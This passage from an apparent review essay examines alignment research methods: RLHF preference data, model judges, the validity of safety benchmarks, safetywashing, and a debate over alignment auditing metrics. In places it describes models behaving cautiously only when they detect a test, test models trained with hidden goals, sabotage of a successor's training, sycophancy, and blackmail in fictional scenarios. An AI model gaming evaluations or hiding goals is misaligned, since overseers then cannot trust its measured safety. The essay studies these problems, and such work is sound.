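| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

Most raters prefer A to either alternative, but B gets the highest reward. Without C in the data, A would get the highest reward. Neither outcome is obviously wrong, since B is nobody's last choice and A is the last choice of 40 people. But the result depends on which answers the developers included and on a voting rule they may not know they are using.

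The same paper also offers the best defense of preference data. In narrow settings such as buying groceries or planning a trip, people usually know how to weigh cost against quality, and a single score represents their choices well enough. More importantly, when a developer asks people labeling answers for RLHF which answer is less harmful, they mostly apply a standard of harmlessness rather than report their own tastes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that existing methods, which researchers describe as satisfying preferences, already align models with standards for a particular role.

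On this reading, the 82 percent partly reflects how researchers describe their work. A preference can be good evidence about a value without being the same thing. 91 percent of the papers also don't specify whose standard of harmlessness the raters apply. If most raters fail to notice a particular kind of slur, the majority will call it harmless. One remedy Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss is to give more weight to the people the harm affects most.

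"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes aligning each system with standards for its role, negotiated by everyone with a stake. A good assistant, for example, would respect its user's autonomy on hard choices and might refuse to help hurt a third party. The proposal is attractive, but negotiation is slow, and the paper leaves the content of the standards for society to decide. In the meantime, developers would probably still collect comparisons of model outputs to train their next models.

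According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the habit of reducing values to preferences comes from rational choice theory and statistical decision theory, which influenced reinforcement learning and through it alignment research. Alignment research may therefore have acquired economists' picture of human beings through machine learning, but the picture did not originate in machine learning. Reducing values to preferences is a way of operationalizing them rather than one of the values that stood out in the 2022 study, and alignment researchers might have learned it directly from economics.

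### Model judges in place of people

Replacing human raters looks more like a practice that alignment research inherited from machine learning. Smart and colleagues noticed early on that many of the papers they reviewed used language models instead of people to label training data and judge results, so they added a question about it to their list. They call the trend "alignment without humans" and cite six papers to illustrate researchers' reasons for it. Two treat people as an unreliable source on their own preferences, and four give cost or time as the reason.

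Lee and colleagues did the best-known test of whether a language model's preference labels can replace human ones. They showed a model two answers, asked which was better, and recorded the probability it assigned to each. Because such models tend to favor an answer for its position, they asked again with the order reversed and averaged the results. They then trained one chatbot on these labels and another on human labels. For helpfulness, people preferred the model-labeled chatbot to the starting model 63 percent of the time and the human-labeled one 64 percent. On harmlessness, the model-labeled chatbot scored 88 percent and the human-labeled one 76. The model's labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. The result is fairly convincing because people did the final judging.

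Banerjee and colleagues compared human and synthetic preference data at equal cost. They estimate that a human comparison costs about $1.30 and a synthetic one, in which models write the conversation and choose the better response, about one cent. For $400, a developer gets 307 human comparisons or roughly 39,000 synthetic ones. Synthetic data gave most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars. Human data overtook it on helpfulness for two of the three models tested, but only at $13,000, and never overtook it on summarization. Another language model judged the results, and two of the researchers checked its verdicts on 50 comparisons per task. That is a small check against the possibility that the judge favored the same kinds of answers as the models that produced the synthetic data.

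A paper that praises cheap labels is appealing to efficiency as the 2022 annotators defined it, since they counted low cost and savings of labels under that value. Lambert attributes the dominance of model judges in evaluation to their low price. He adds that cheap labels have let people experiment with RLHF who could never have afforded to otherwise. None of the papers the 2022 annotators read demonstrated this kind of benefit when they praised efficiency.

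But human ratings are noisy. In the check by Banerjee and colleagues, the two human raters agreed with each other on 60 percent of summaries (kappa 0.21), while the model agreed with one of them on 78 percent and with the other on 66 percent. On helpfulness, however, the raters agreed with each other more often than with the model. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports a stronger result for a more specific task. Six people and a model judged whether answers broke a particular written rule, and the model matched the human labels 86.7 percent of the time, about as often as the people matched each other.

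Model judges can be biased even when their scores agree with human scores. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of advice on business decisions, found that a model's scores correlated with human scores better than the human scores did with one another, but the model rated the best systems too high and the worst too low, and it did not capture the diversity of human opinion. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that model judges can favor superficial features such as response length.

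Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data have high noise and low bias. Collecting more data reduces noise but not bias. If each rater picks the better answer 65 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of 11 raters picks it 85 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 almost always does. If a model judge is biased toward long answers, asking it a hundred times won't remove the bias.

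But human mistakes may not be independent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data. This reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Random errors would mostly have cancelled out, so removing them should have changed the averages much less. The inconsistent raters may also have held different views from the rest, which would produce a similar shift.

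Ghafouri and colleagues base their explanation on decades of survey research. People often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or make one up on the spot, especially on unfamiliar moral questions. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that ratings are probably sound when one answer is clearly better. For harder cases, they recommend repeating questions to check for consistent answers, rewording unclear questions, and discarding uninformative answers.

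Cost looks like the main reason for the switch, since these remedies cost money and a model judge saves it. Noise seems to be one reason the switch often does little damage. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Banerjee and colleagues got better results from mixing human and model labels than from using the better source alone. Liu and colleagues report some theoretical guarantees for methods that correct many biased model labels with a few good human ones.

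Smart and colleagues worry that removing people leaves fewer ways to contest the values in a model. On the other hand, a model judge can follow written instructions, which outsiders can criticize if the developer publishes them, while they can't easily question a few dozen anonymous raters. But these instructions often still use vague words. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. If a model judge consistently applies one of these meanings, the disagreement will disappear from the data before anyone has decided which meaning the developer wanted.

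## What a safety benchmark score measures

A model judge that always applies the same meaning of "helpful" gives consistent scores, but they can still measure the wrong thing. Safety benchmarks, which are meant to measure harmful or unwanted behavior such as deception or compliance with dangerous requests, can have the same problem. Their results drive leaderboards, release decisions and marketing, according to *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), so anyone who relies on a score needs to know what it measures.

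### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what people say it measures. Psychologists needed the idea because they can't observe intelligence or anxiety directly, only people's answers to questions. They call the unseen property behind the answers a construct. A model's safety is also a construct, since testers see only what the model did on the items they tried.

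The idea has stricter and looser versions. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) adopts a strict one, under which a test is valid only if the property it is meant to measure exists and differences in that property cause differences in the scores. A thermometer meets this standard because heat makes its liquid rise. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) follows a tradition in which a score is valid or invalid for a particular use. On this view, a model's refusal rate on dangerous requests may be good evidence that last week's update didn't break its safety training, but poor evidence that teenagers can safely confide in the model.

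Safety benchmarks leave out part of the property they are meant to measure, as a driving test would if it were held entirely in a parking lot. They also measure things other than that property, just as a math exam with long, wordy questions partly measures reading.

### What 210 safety benchmarks leave out

The broadest survey is *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* by Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026). They define safety as any effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI, so their sample includes tests of bias and privacy. They searched conference papers and preprints for the word "benchmark" together with terms such as "safety", "alignment" or "fairness", and coded the results in batches until further batches revealed no new patterns.

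| Feature | Benchmarks | Share of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a fixed, predefined set of test data | 186 | 89% |
| Tests only known, predefined risks | 170 | 81% |
| Relies mainly or only on pass or fail rates | 166 | 79% |
| Uses single-turn exchanges | 143 | 68% |
| Bases its definitions on an established framework, regulation or social standard | 79 | 38% |
| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 | 17% |
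| Gives a principled reason for those levels | 14 | 7% |

A typical benchmark of known risks is a fixed list of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its safety training. Another 33 benchmarks search for new examples of a familiar risk, for instance by generating attacks automatically. Only two could plausibly reveal a risk that nobody had anticipated. In one, researchers had language models write the tests and found unexpected tendencies such as sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. A fixed test can't be expected to cover dangers its makers didn't know about, so passing it is evidence only about the dangers on its list.

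Single-turn tests leave out harms that develop over a conversation. A user might split a dangerous request into ten innocent-looking messages, or a distressed teenager might only gradually reveal what is wrong.

Pass rates, like the "harmless rate" of Lee and colleagues, count a trivial failure and a grave one equally. Severity grades could fix this, but of the 36 benchmarks that have them, 22 base them on the authors' own judgment or on labels from a language model, or give no reason for them. The grades are also hard to add up. On a scale from 1 to 4, adding them makes four failures at level 1 equal to one at level 4, which would be absurd if level 4 means someone dies.

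Yu and colleagues advise readers to treat their counts as trends. One person coded each benchmark and another checked the result, so they have no independent measure of agreement between coders. Their search also required the word "benchmark", which excludes safety research based on interviews or accident reports. The survey therefore can't show how much safety research depends on benchmarks, but Silva found that safety papers rely heavily on automated metrics, which suggests that much of it does.

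### From refusal rates to exposure

A refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. It reveals little about how often users will see harmful content, because people make some kinds of request far more often than others. Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence,

where prevalence is the share of real queries that fall into the category. For Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, they take refusal rates from a benchmark called AIR 2024 and prevalence from WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with chatbots.

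| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Exposure per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | about 0.00001 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | about 0.00007 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.848 | 0.0079 | about 0.0012 |
| Sexual content | 0.806 | 0.0593 | about 0.0115 |

The self-harm figure, for example, is 0.022 × 0.0005. The refusal rates look fairly similar, but the estimated exposure to sexual content is about a thousand times that for self-harm content, because the model fails about nine times as often on sexual requests and users make them about 119 times as often. (These figures follow the paper's appendix, where the arithmetic works. The main table swaps the refusal rates and results for violence and sexual content.)

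The formula assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as it refuses test prompts, although test writers often choose prompts for their difficulty. It also assumes that both sources define "sexual content" the same way. It ignores severity, even though one answer that encourages a suicide may do more harm than a thousand explicit stories.

Yu and colleagues add severity in a worked example about copyright. GPT-4 Turbo failed on 0.6 percent of copyright-related jailbreaks in HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. They multiply this rate by the share of queries that use jailbreaks (about 1 percent), the chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit (0.2 percent), the yearly queries on a platform with a thousand daily users (3.65 million) and typical damages ($31,591). This gives about $14,000 a year, which they round to $10,000. They offer the figure only as an illustration,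 and the inputs are rough. The damages figure is an average on a logarithmic scale, which gives little weight to a few enormous awards, so the true expected cost would be higher. The benchmark supplies only the failure rate, and a developer who looks at it alone doesn't know the other four numbers.

The same team's small benchmark on adolescent mental health shows how much a score's intended use matters. In scenarios about suicide attempts that led to injury, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate responses 12.5 percent of the time. The team estimated that the burden of harm was about 14 times larger for the OpenAI model, mainly because it put ChatGPT's share of the teenage audience at 59 percent and Claude's at 3 percent. The burden estimate could help a regulator decide which company to look at first, but it would mislead a parent choosing between the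 two chatbots.

### Testing safety scores against capability

A safety score may also pick up capability, a model's general skill at tasks such as reasoning, knowledge and coding. In that case a developer could train a larger model, watch the safety score rise and announce progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, named the practice in their title and made the first large attempt to measure how many benchmarks allow it. Their method for chat models has five steps:

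1. Make a table with a row for each of 26 models and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, such as MMLU and collections of math problems.
2. Rescale every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that the tests share a common scale.
3. Find the first principal component, the weighted sum of the columns that spreads the models out as much as possible. Each model's weighted sum is its capability score.
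4. Run the same models on a safety benchmark, and reverse the scoring if necessary so that a higher score means safer.
5. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores, which compares the order of the models and ignores the size of the gaps between them.

Model i's capability score is the sum over benchmarks j of w(j) × z(i, j), where z(i, j) is the model's rescaled result on benchmark j and w(j) is that benchmark's weight. The first principal component captured 70.8 percent of the variation among the chat models, so one number summarizes the 12 tests reasonably well. Scores ranged from −7.56 for a tiny Qwen model to 4.85 for one of Mistral's largest models.

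A Spearman correlation is 100 percent if two rankings match exactly and −100 percent if one reverses the other. Suppose five models finish 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. With d as each model's difference in rank and n as the number of models, the correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 24/120 = 80 percent.

For comparison, Ren and colleagues report that scores on the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5 percent, and that pairs of capability benchmarks correlate at 67.5 percent on average. They call any correlation under 40 percent low.

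| What the benchmark covers | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Answers people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Hard science questions | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Understanding long passages | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Bias in decisions about people | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
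| Bias when the facts are unclear | BBQ Ambiguous | −37.3% |
| Resisting jailbreaks | three attacks on HarmBench | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Ethical conduct in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Avoiding sycophancy | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP, three parts | −81.1% to −87.5% |

They conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks are closely tied to capability. Of the 22 correlations for chat models in their main results, ten are above 40 percent. The share depends on what counts as a safety benchmark, though. The sample includes GPQA, a graduate-level science exam that would be expected to measure capability, and QuALITY, a reading test. Both are included because researchers use them to study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that know more than their supervisors.

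A strong negative correlation with general capability is also no better evidence than a strong positive one that a benchmark measures a property distinct from capability. Models that know less about weapons get higher safety scores on WMDP, and the correlation is near −87 percent, so general capability almost determines the result. Ren and colleagues class WMDP as hard to abuse, which is right as far as advertising is concerned, because a bigger model gets a worse score.

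The clearest example is calibration. A calibrated model is right 70 percent of the time when it reports 70 percent confidence. A common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the actual outcome, so lower is better. The score combines calibration error with a term that shrinks as accuracy approaches 100 percent.

| Model | Stated confidence | Actually right | Calibration error (squared) | Accuracy part | Brier score |
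|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| B | 99% | 90% | 0.008 | 0.09 | 0.098 |

In this invented case, model B is overconfident but still gets a much better Brier score because it is more accurate. Across real chat models, the Brier score's correlation with accuracy was 95.5 percent. Measuring calibration error alone, without the accuracy part of the score, reduced that correlation to 20.1 percent.

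A researcher can also avoid mistaking capability gains for safety gains by comparing safety methods on a single model, since capability then changes little. Ren and colleagues argue that such norms don't hold up once a score becomes popular. For example, BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions with clear answers only as a control for the unclear ones. Scores on these control questions have a 76.8 percent correlation with capability, but Google DeepMind reported them as a safety result.

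### What the correlations leave open

Newer models tend to be more capable and also to have had more safety training. A benchmark that measured only the effects of safety training could therefore correlate with capability across models. Developers could also change a benchmark's correlation with capability by training future models differently. If they removed weapons knowledge from their best models, for example, the correlation for WMDP would start to rise.

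Ren and colleagues partly checked this objection by repeating the analysis on 27 base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't been trained as chatbots. Safety training can explain little of the pattern in these models, yet the correlations were still 90.5 percent for QuALITY, 69.7 percent for TruthfulQA and 64.2 percent for MT-Bench. So safety training probably explains some of the link in chat models but not most of it, at least on these tests.

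Another objection is that some safety properties do improve with capability. A pharmacist who reads well makes fewer prescription errors, and the number of errors still measures the pharmacy's safety. Ren and colleagues accept this, and recommend that safety researchers work on something else in such cases, because larger models will improve the property anyway. A high correlation with capability is therefore a good reason to doubt that a rising score reflects specific work on safety, but it doesn't prove that the benchmark is invalid. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good either, since scores assigned by coin toss would have a correlation near zero.

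The correlations also depend on which models were tested. These ranged from half a billion to 180 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the smallest will do badly on almost anything that requires understanding a question. A company choosing among the five best models would want to know how the benchmark ranks those five, and these correlations don't show that. Chance affects the correlations as well. With 26 independent models, a correlation of 60 percent has a margin of error from roughly 30 to 80 percent, and models from the same developer are not independent.

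### How later studies changed the picture

Wang and colleagues ran four benchmarks for agents, which are models that act through tools such as email or a web browser, on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. On one of the benchmarks, R-Judge, the link with capability depended on the scoring rule. In R-Judge, a model reads 571 records of what an agent did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The correlation with MMLU was 0.71 for balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, and 0.16 for the share of safe records labeled correctly. Both scores were calculated from the same answers to the same records, so there is no single answer to whether R-Judge measures capability.

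R-Judge's official score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. About 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 52.7 percent of the time, which gives

F1 = 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69.

This program can't distinguish safe from unsafe, yet its F1 score is higher than those of five of the 21 models tested. Statisticians have known for years that F1 can produce this kind of result.

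AgentHarm, another of the four, has a less obvious weakness. Its score depends on how much of a harmful task an agent completes, whether or not the agent refuses, so a model that tries to do harm but lacks the skill to succeed counts as safe. Among the 18 models that completed the three main benchmarks, the safest on AgentHarm was Llama-3.1-8B, which had the second-lowest score on GPQA. Capable models such as o3-mini also did well, so incompetence can't fully explain the good scores, but the score alone doesn't distinguish incompetence from restraint.

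The study also shows how easily small samples can mislead. Wang and colleagues found an apparent tradeoff between AgentHarm scores and correctly recognizing safe records on R-Judge, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

More encouragingly, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72, after adjusting for knowledge, between AgentHarm and a separate test of whether models comply with jailbreaks. Two different tests seem to detect the same tendency to go along with harmful requests, and general knowledge doesn't explain it. With 19 models the estimate is imprecise, and their reported range is 0.17 to 0.97. More knowledgeable models did somewhat worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, which agrees with the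 negative correlations Ren and colleagues found for some kinds of conduct.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a much larger sample of 192 models and eight benchmarks. They applied item response theory, a method from educational testing, which assumes that

probability of passing an item = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the strength of the model's tendency, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates models with a strong tendency from those with a weak one. When a is 1, this is the formula used for reward models, with θ and b as the two scores. If θ is one point higher than b, the model passes 73 percent of the time when a is 1 and 95 percent of the time when a is 3.

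A single factor explained 47 percent of the differences between models on the eight benchmarks, while three factors explained 77 percent, which suggests that the benchmarks don't all measure one thing called safety. The team named these factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. HarmBench belongs to the first, and its scores have a correlation of about −0.7 with scores on a test of whether models answer harmless requests that look dangerous. A high HarmBench score therefore partly reflects a tendency to refuse. Anyone who treats it as a measure of safety has implicitly decided that refusing too much does little harm, which is the kind of judgment Rudner described.

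The factors also closely match the types of scoring tool. Language models grade all four benchmarks in the refusal group, simple text matching scores both in the contextual harm group, and smaller trained scoring programs score the two in the truthfulness group. Some of the separation between factors may therefore come from differences between the graders rather than in the models' behavior. Scoring the same answers with several tools would show whether it does, and the team has already collected the answers.

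### The HarmBench audit

Even a single benchmark can combine several properties. Stewart and colleagues looked for a measure of one property, the tendency to refuse harmful requests, in HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard that averages five benchmarks. Four of the five could plausibly measure it. On three of these, the 81 models passed 92 to 94 percent of items on average, so the tests barely distinguish among them. Only the fourth, HarmBench, still distinguished among the models, with an average pass rate of 67 percent.

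HarmBench has direct harmful requests (199 usable items), requests that come with a longer context (99) and requests to reproduce copyrighted text (100). Researchers fitted item response models to most of the answers and predicted the rest. If one tendency drove all the answers, a single score (θ) for each language model should have predicted the remaining answers about as well as several scores.

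The best version with a single θ gave the actual outcomes a typical probability of about 72 percent. Using a separate θ for each of the three kinds of item raised this to 77 percent, and the three-part version did better in all five repetitions. (These percentages are converted from the paper's log losses of 0.322 and 0.258.) The tendencies behind direct and contextual requests were closely related, with a correlation of 0.785. Copyright was less closely related to either, with correlations of 0.451 and 0.603.

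Stewart and colleagues offer a sensible explanation. Whether a model can reproduce a song lyric depends mostly on whether it memorized the lyric in training, which has little to do with recognizing danger. But copyright items make up a quarter of the score. A model that passes 90 percent of the non-copyright items and 20 percent of the copyright items scores about 72 percent overall. A model that passes 66.5 percent of the non-copyright items and 90 percent of the copyright items gets about the same score, although it complies with more than three times as many of the non-copyright harmful requests.

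When the team removed the copyright items, separating direct from contextual requests still improved the predictions, but only slightly, from a typical probability of 74.6 percent to 75.7 percent. There is strong evidence against combining copyright with everything else, but much weaker evidence against treating the other 298 items as measuring roughly one tendency. For many purposes, a single score for those items would probably be enough.

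The audit also compared OpenAI's models with Anthropic's. Among models with the same estimated overall tendency to refuse, the two developers' models still differed on 13 items. When the team estimated this tendency separately for each of the three kinds of item, the developers' models differed on only one item. This fits the idea that the overall score creates some apparent differences between companies by mixing unlike items. It doesn't rule out real differences, because the separate estimates can absorb them and the comparison included only 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models. The team counted an answer as a pass only when both language-model graders gave it full marks, so a different grading rule might change the pattern.

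### The model and the system around it

*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that most benchmarks wrongly test the model alone instead of the system in which it is used. For example, two clinics could use the same model in different ways. One passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model and shows the first answer. The other adds instructions that make the model ask about medical history, current medication and allergies first. The two systems behave differently, but no test of the model alone could distinguish them. The paper writes behavior as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is the software and instructions around it, and C is the setting. M determines B only if S and C are fixed.

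The team had two outside coders grade 16 benchmarks on eight aspects of interaction, from 0 for absent to 2 for explicitly measured. The coders agreed closely (kappa of 0.87). None of the benchmarks scores whether a model helps users check its answers, for example by giving sources or admitting uncertainty. Only one gives even partial credit for letting users steer how the model reaches an answer. Researchers can also discard information when they turn data into a benchmark. Arena-Hard consists of prompts filtered from Chatbot Arena, but it lost credit on three of the four aspects for which Chatbot Arena received some.

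The sample includes two capability tests, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, and a test of model judges, JudgeBench. Nobody would expect these three to score help with checking answers, but the count is still zero without them. A more serious limit is that the eight aspects come from research on how people use computers, including the team's own earlier work. Vishwarupe and colleagues concede that a list drawn from other alignment research would produce a different audit.

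They also tested whether the missing measurements would matter. Coders graded 180 conversations with three models under four sets of instructions, without knowing which setup they were reading. Instructions to help users check answers raised Claude Opus 4.7's score for doing so from 0.42 to the maximum of 2, while GPT-4o's stayed at 0.33. Since the instructions requested the behavior that the coders graded, this is partly a test of how well each model follows instructions. It still shows that a score for the bare model can be a poor guide to the finished product, and that the size of the error varies between models.

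Defenders of model-level tests reply that they are cheap, repeatable and comparable across laboratories, whereas every product is different. Vishwarupe and colleagues agree that comparability matters and suggest testing models under a few standard setups. Results would then remain largely comparable, but a particular clinic would still use a different setup from the ones tested.

### Which faults come from machine learning

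Many faults of safety benchmarks also appear in capability benchmarks, so the special difficulty of safety can't be their main cause. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from machine learning and language research and found weaknesses in nearly every paper. Only about half of the papers discussed validity at all. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), most AI researchers treat benchmark results and capabilities as the same thing when they report results. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites findings that only 16 percent of the 445 papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and that 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks no longer separate the leading models well.

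Missing error margins, tests used past their usefulness and averages that combine unlike items are therefore general habits of the field. A pass rate of 67 percent on 400 items, for example, has a margin of error of nearly five points either way, so a two-point lead may be chance. The use of F1 on R-Judge, the inclusion of copyright items in HarmBench's total and the use of the Brier score to measure calibration are similar cases, and in each a better number could have been calculated from the same answers.

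Benchmark scores also have faults that alignment research did not inherit from machine learning. Serious harm is rare, and ruling out rare events takes many tests. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. A perfect score on 400 items is compatible with a failure rate of 0.75 percent, or 75 failures in 10,000 similar requests. Showing that the rate is under one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. Real attackers also keep changing their methods, so the tests would soon stop representing their attacks.

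Safety scores are also easier to fake than capability scores. A model can look safe by behaving well whenever it detects a test, but it can't answer a hard chemistry question correctly by pretending to know chemistry. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues simulated this kind of faking by telling models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. When the models became cautious on only some items, an unusual pattern of passes and failures revealed at least 80 percent of the cases, but the same check wrongly flagged 10 percent of ordinary models. If a model is cautious on every item, the pattern looks normal, and testers need earlier results from the same model to notice a change.

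Benchmarks neglect severity partly because ranking harms involves moral disagreement that no scoring rule can remove. But medicine has a standard scale for injuries and computer security has one for software flaws, as Yu and colleagues point out, so this difficulty doesn't explain why 174 of 210 benchmarks don't distinguish levels of severity at all. Some correlation between safety scores and capability is also unavoidable, because understanding a request helps a model handle it safely. The correlations for GPQA and QuALITY, however, arise because safety researchers adopted tests of knowledge and reading.

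Safety research's reuse of machine learning datasets is better evidence of carryover than the general resemblance between the two fields. The evidence is less direct for the habit of averaging pass rates. Older safety engineering considers both how likely a failure is and how bad it would be, which suggests that safety researchers without a background in machine learning might have chosen different measures. The survey can't confirm this because its search for papers with the word "benchmark" mainly finds researchers who had already adopted machine learning's way of testing.

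## Whether alignment should organize itself around a number

Safety researchers may reuse machine learning's ways of testing out of habit. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argues that at least one branch of alignment research should adopt them deliberately, along with machine learning's idea of progress.

Many branches of machine learning have a progress metric, a number whose improvement the field accepts as progress. Architecture researchers try to lower perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, and performance engineers try to make systems process more data per second. Both groups rarely have to wonder what counts as success. But an alignment researcher who stops a model from flattering its users may not know whether they have made progress on alignment or only removed one symptom.

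Marks thinks this hurts the field in several ways. Newcomers don't know what to work on. Nobody can tell whether a large research effort such as interpretability is working, so people argue about it. Researchers learn how well a project went mainly from how others receive the paper. A few leading figures end up deciding what is important, although they have limited time, disagree with each other and may be wrong.

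The essay is unusually direct evidence about whether alignment research inherits machine learning's values, because it names the branches of machine learning that alignment researchers should imitate and gives reasons. However, it shows what one researcher wants, not what the field has done.

### The proposed metric

Marks's proposal concerns alignment auditing, which means investigating a model for worrying behaviors or goals. It works like this:

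1. Researchers train a test model to have a known problem, such as a hidden goal.
2. An auditing agent, itself an AI system, investigates the test model without knowing what the problem is.
3. Researchers repeat the audit many times and record how often the agent finds the problem.
4. They give the agent a new tool, such as a search engine for the training data, and run the audits again.

Some researchers build tools that compare two versions of a model, and test them by checking whether the reported differences look real. Marks would instead give such a tool to an auditing agent and see whether the agent more often discovers that training on insecure code has made a model misbehave broadly. The change in the agent's success rate would show how much the tool helps.

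When researchers plant a problem in a model, they know what the auditor should find. In an ordinary model, they can check the problems an auditor reports, but they can't count the ones it missed. They can also repeat the test with an AI auditor, but not with the same human auditor.

Small improvements take many repeated audits to detect. If a tool raises the success rate from 50 to 60 percent, it takes about 190 audits with the tool and 190 without it to make chance an unlikely explanation. But 380 audits of a single test model show only that the tool helps with that model. Marks had only one high-quality test model for open-ended audits, and the team used it both to develop and to evaluate the auditing agents.

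Marks acknowledges this weakness and several others. A person who knows the answer may accidentally steer the agent toward it while writing its instructions. That would spoil the test, because the hard part of an audit is working out what to suspect. Once an agent suspects that a model sabotages the training of its successor, confirming the suspicion is fairly easy. The test models will also have to change as AI systems do. Marks therefore claims only that this is the right kind of metric, and that it needs a lot more work before anyone should rely on it.

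One commenter on the essay doubted that small gains matter, arguing that most auditing methods either fail completely on a given test model or nearly always succeed, so the valuable advances are tools that work on a model where all others failed. Marks takes gradual improvements more seriously, but agrees that building good test models is the hard and important part.

### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo, who previously worked at OpenAI, replied beneath Marks's essay that "numbers-go-up science" is a contradiction in terms. He argues that the greatest scientific advances introduce new concepts, and that no existing scale can compare them with the old ones. Nobody could have listed in advance which puzzles in biology Darwin's theory would solve. If physicists after Galileo had agreed on a number to improve, Ngo argues, they would have missed most of what came later, because they could not have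 known which number would matter.

Ngo also blames machine learning's idea of progress for the alignment problem. The field pursued better scores and never developed a deep explanation of how its systems think, which is a large part of why alignment is hard. Alignment researchers who copied this approach would be neglecting that explanation, the one thing they ought to contribute.

Ngo accepts much of Marks's description of the field but thinks it is how a young science should look. Newcomers are unsure what to do because the subject is confusing, and a metric would give them unwarranted confidence. Ngo thinks researchers should disagree about which research directions are working, and should learn to judge their own results against reality without waiting for their peers to agree.

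Marks replied that measurement and understanding can go together. A good way to show that an insight is real is to solve a problem nobody else can, as atomic physicists did in 1945 by producing a far larger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible.

The two agree that bad metrics are worse than none. Marks doesn't want researchers in general to invent metrics and expects it would go badly if they did. Marks and Ngo disagree about whether this metric is a good one, and whether anyone yet understands alignment well enough to choose one. Marks points out that Ngo's argument would count against *any* concrete problem set in advance, whether or not it involves a number. That seems right, and Ngo says little about what is wrong with auditing games in particular. But Ngo's concern about newcomers is harder to answer, because people who join the field to improve the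 metric may not know its faults as well as Marks does.

Another commenter defended Marks by arguing that alignment is mainly engineering, since its purpose is to build systems with certain properties. If alignment research is hard to verify, people who can't check a result have to trust someone who can. A test that anyone can run would make them less dependent on leading figures. This is probably the best argument for the proposal, provided the test measures the right thing.

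Ngo's *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* extends the objection from metrics to concepts. Ngo argues that alignment researchers wasted effort and sometimes confused themselves by translating their ideas into machine learning's terms. For example, "goal misgeneralization", the term for a model learning a different goal from the one its developers intended, implies that there was a correct way to generalize from the training data. Ngo thinks that "correct" is not well defined here. Ngo says that Open Philanthropy and other groups pushed hard for engagement with machine learning's concepts, and admits to having done the same. This is a participant's recollection, which regret may have colored, but it describes how funders could spread machine learning's habits without any reviewer asking for them. Ngo also grants that contact with machine learning researchers made alignment researchers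 more precise.

### When Goodhart's law applies

The standard warning about progress metrics is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. It holds that once people make a measure their target, it can stop being a good indicator of what it was meant to measure. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes it as a caution against putting statistical measurements under competitive pressure.

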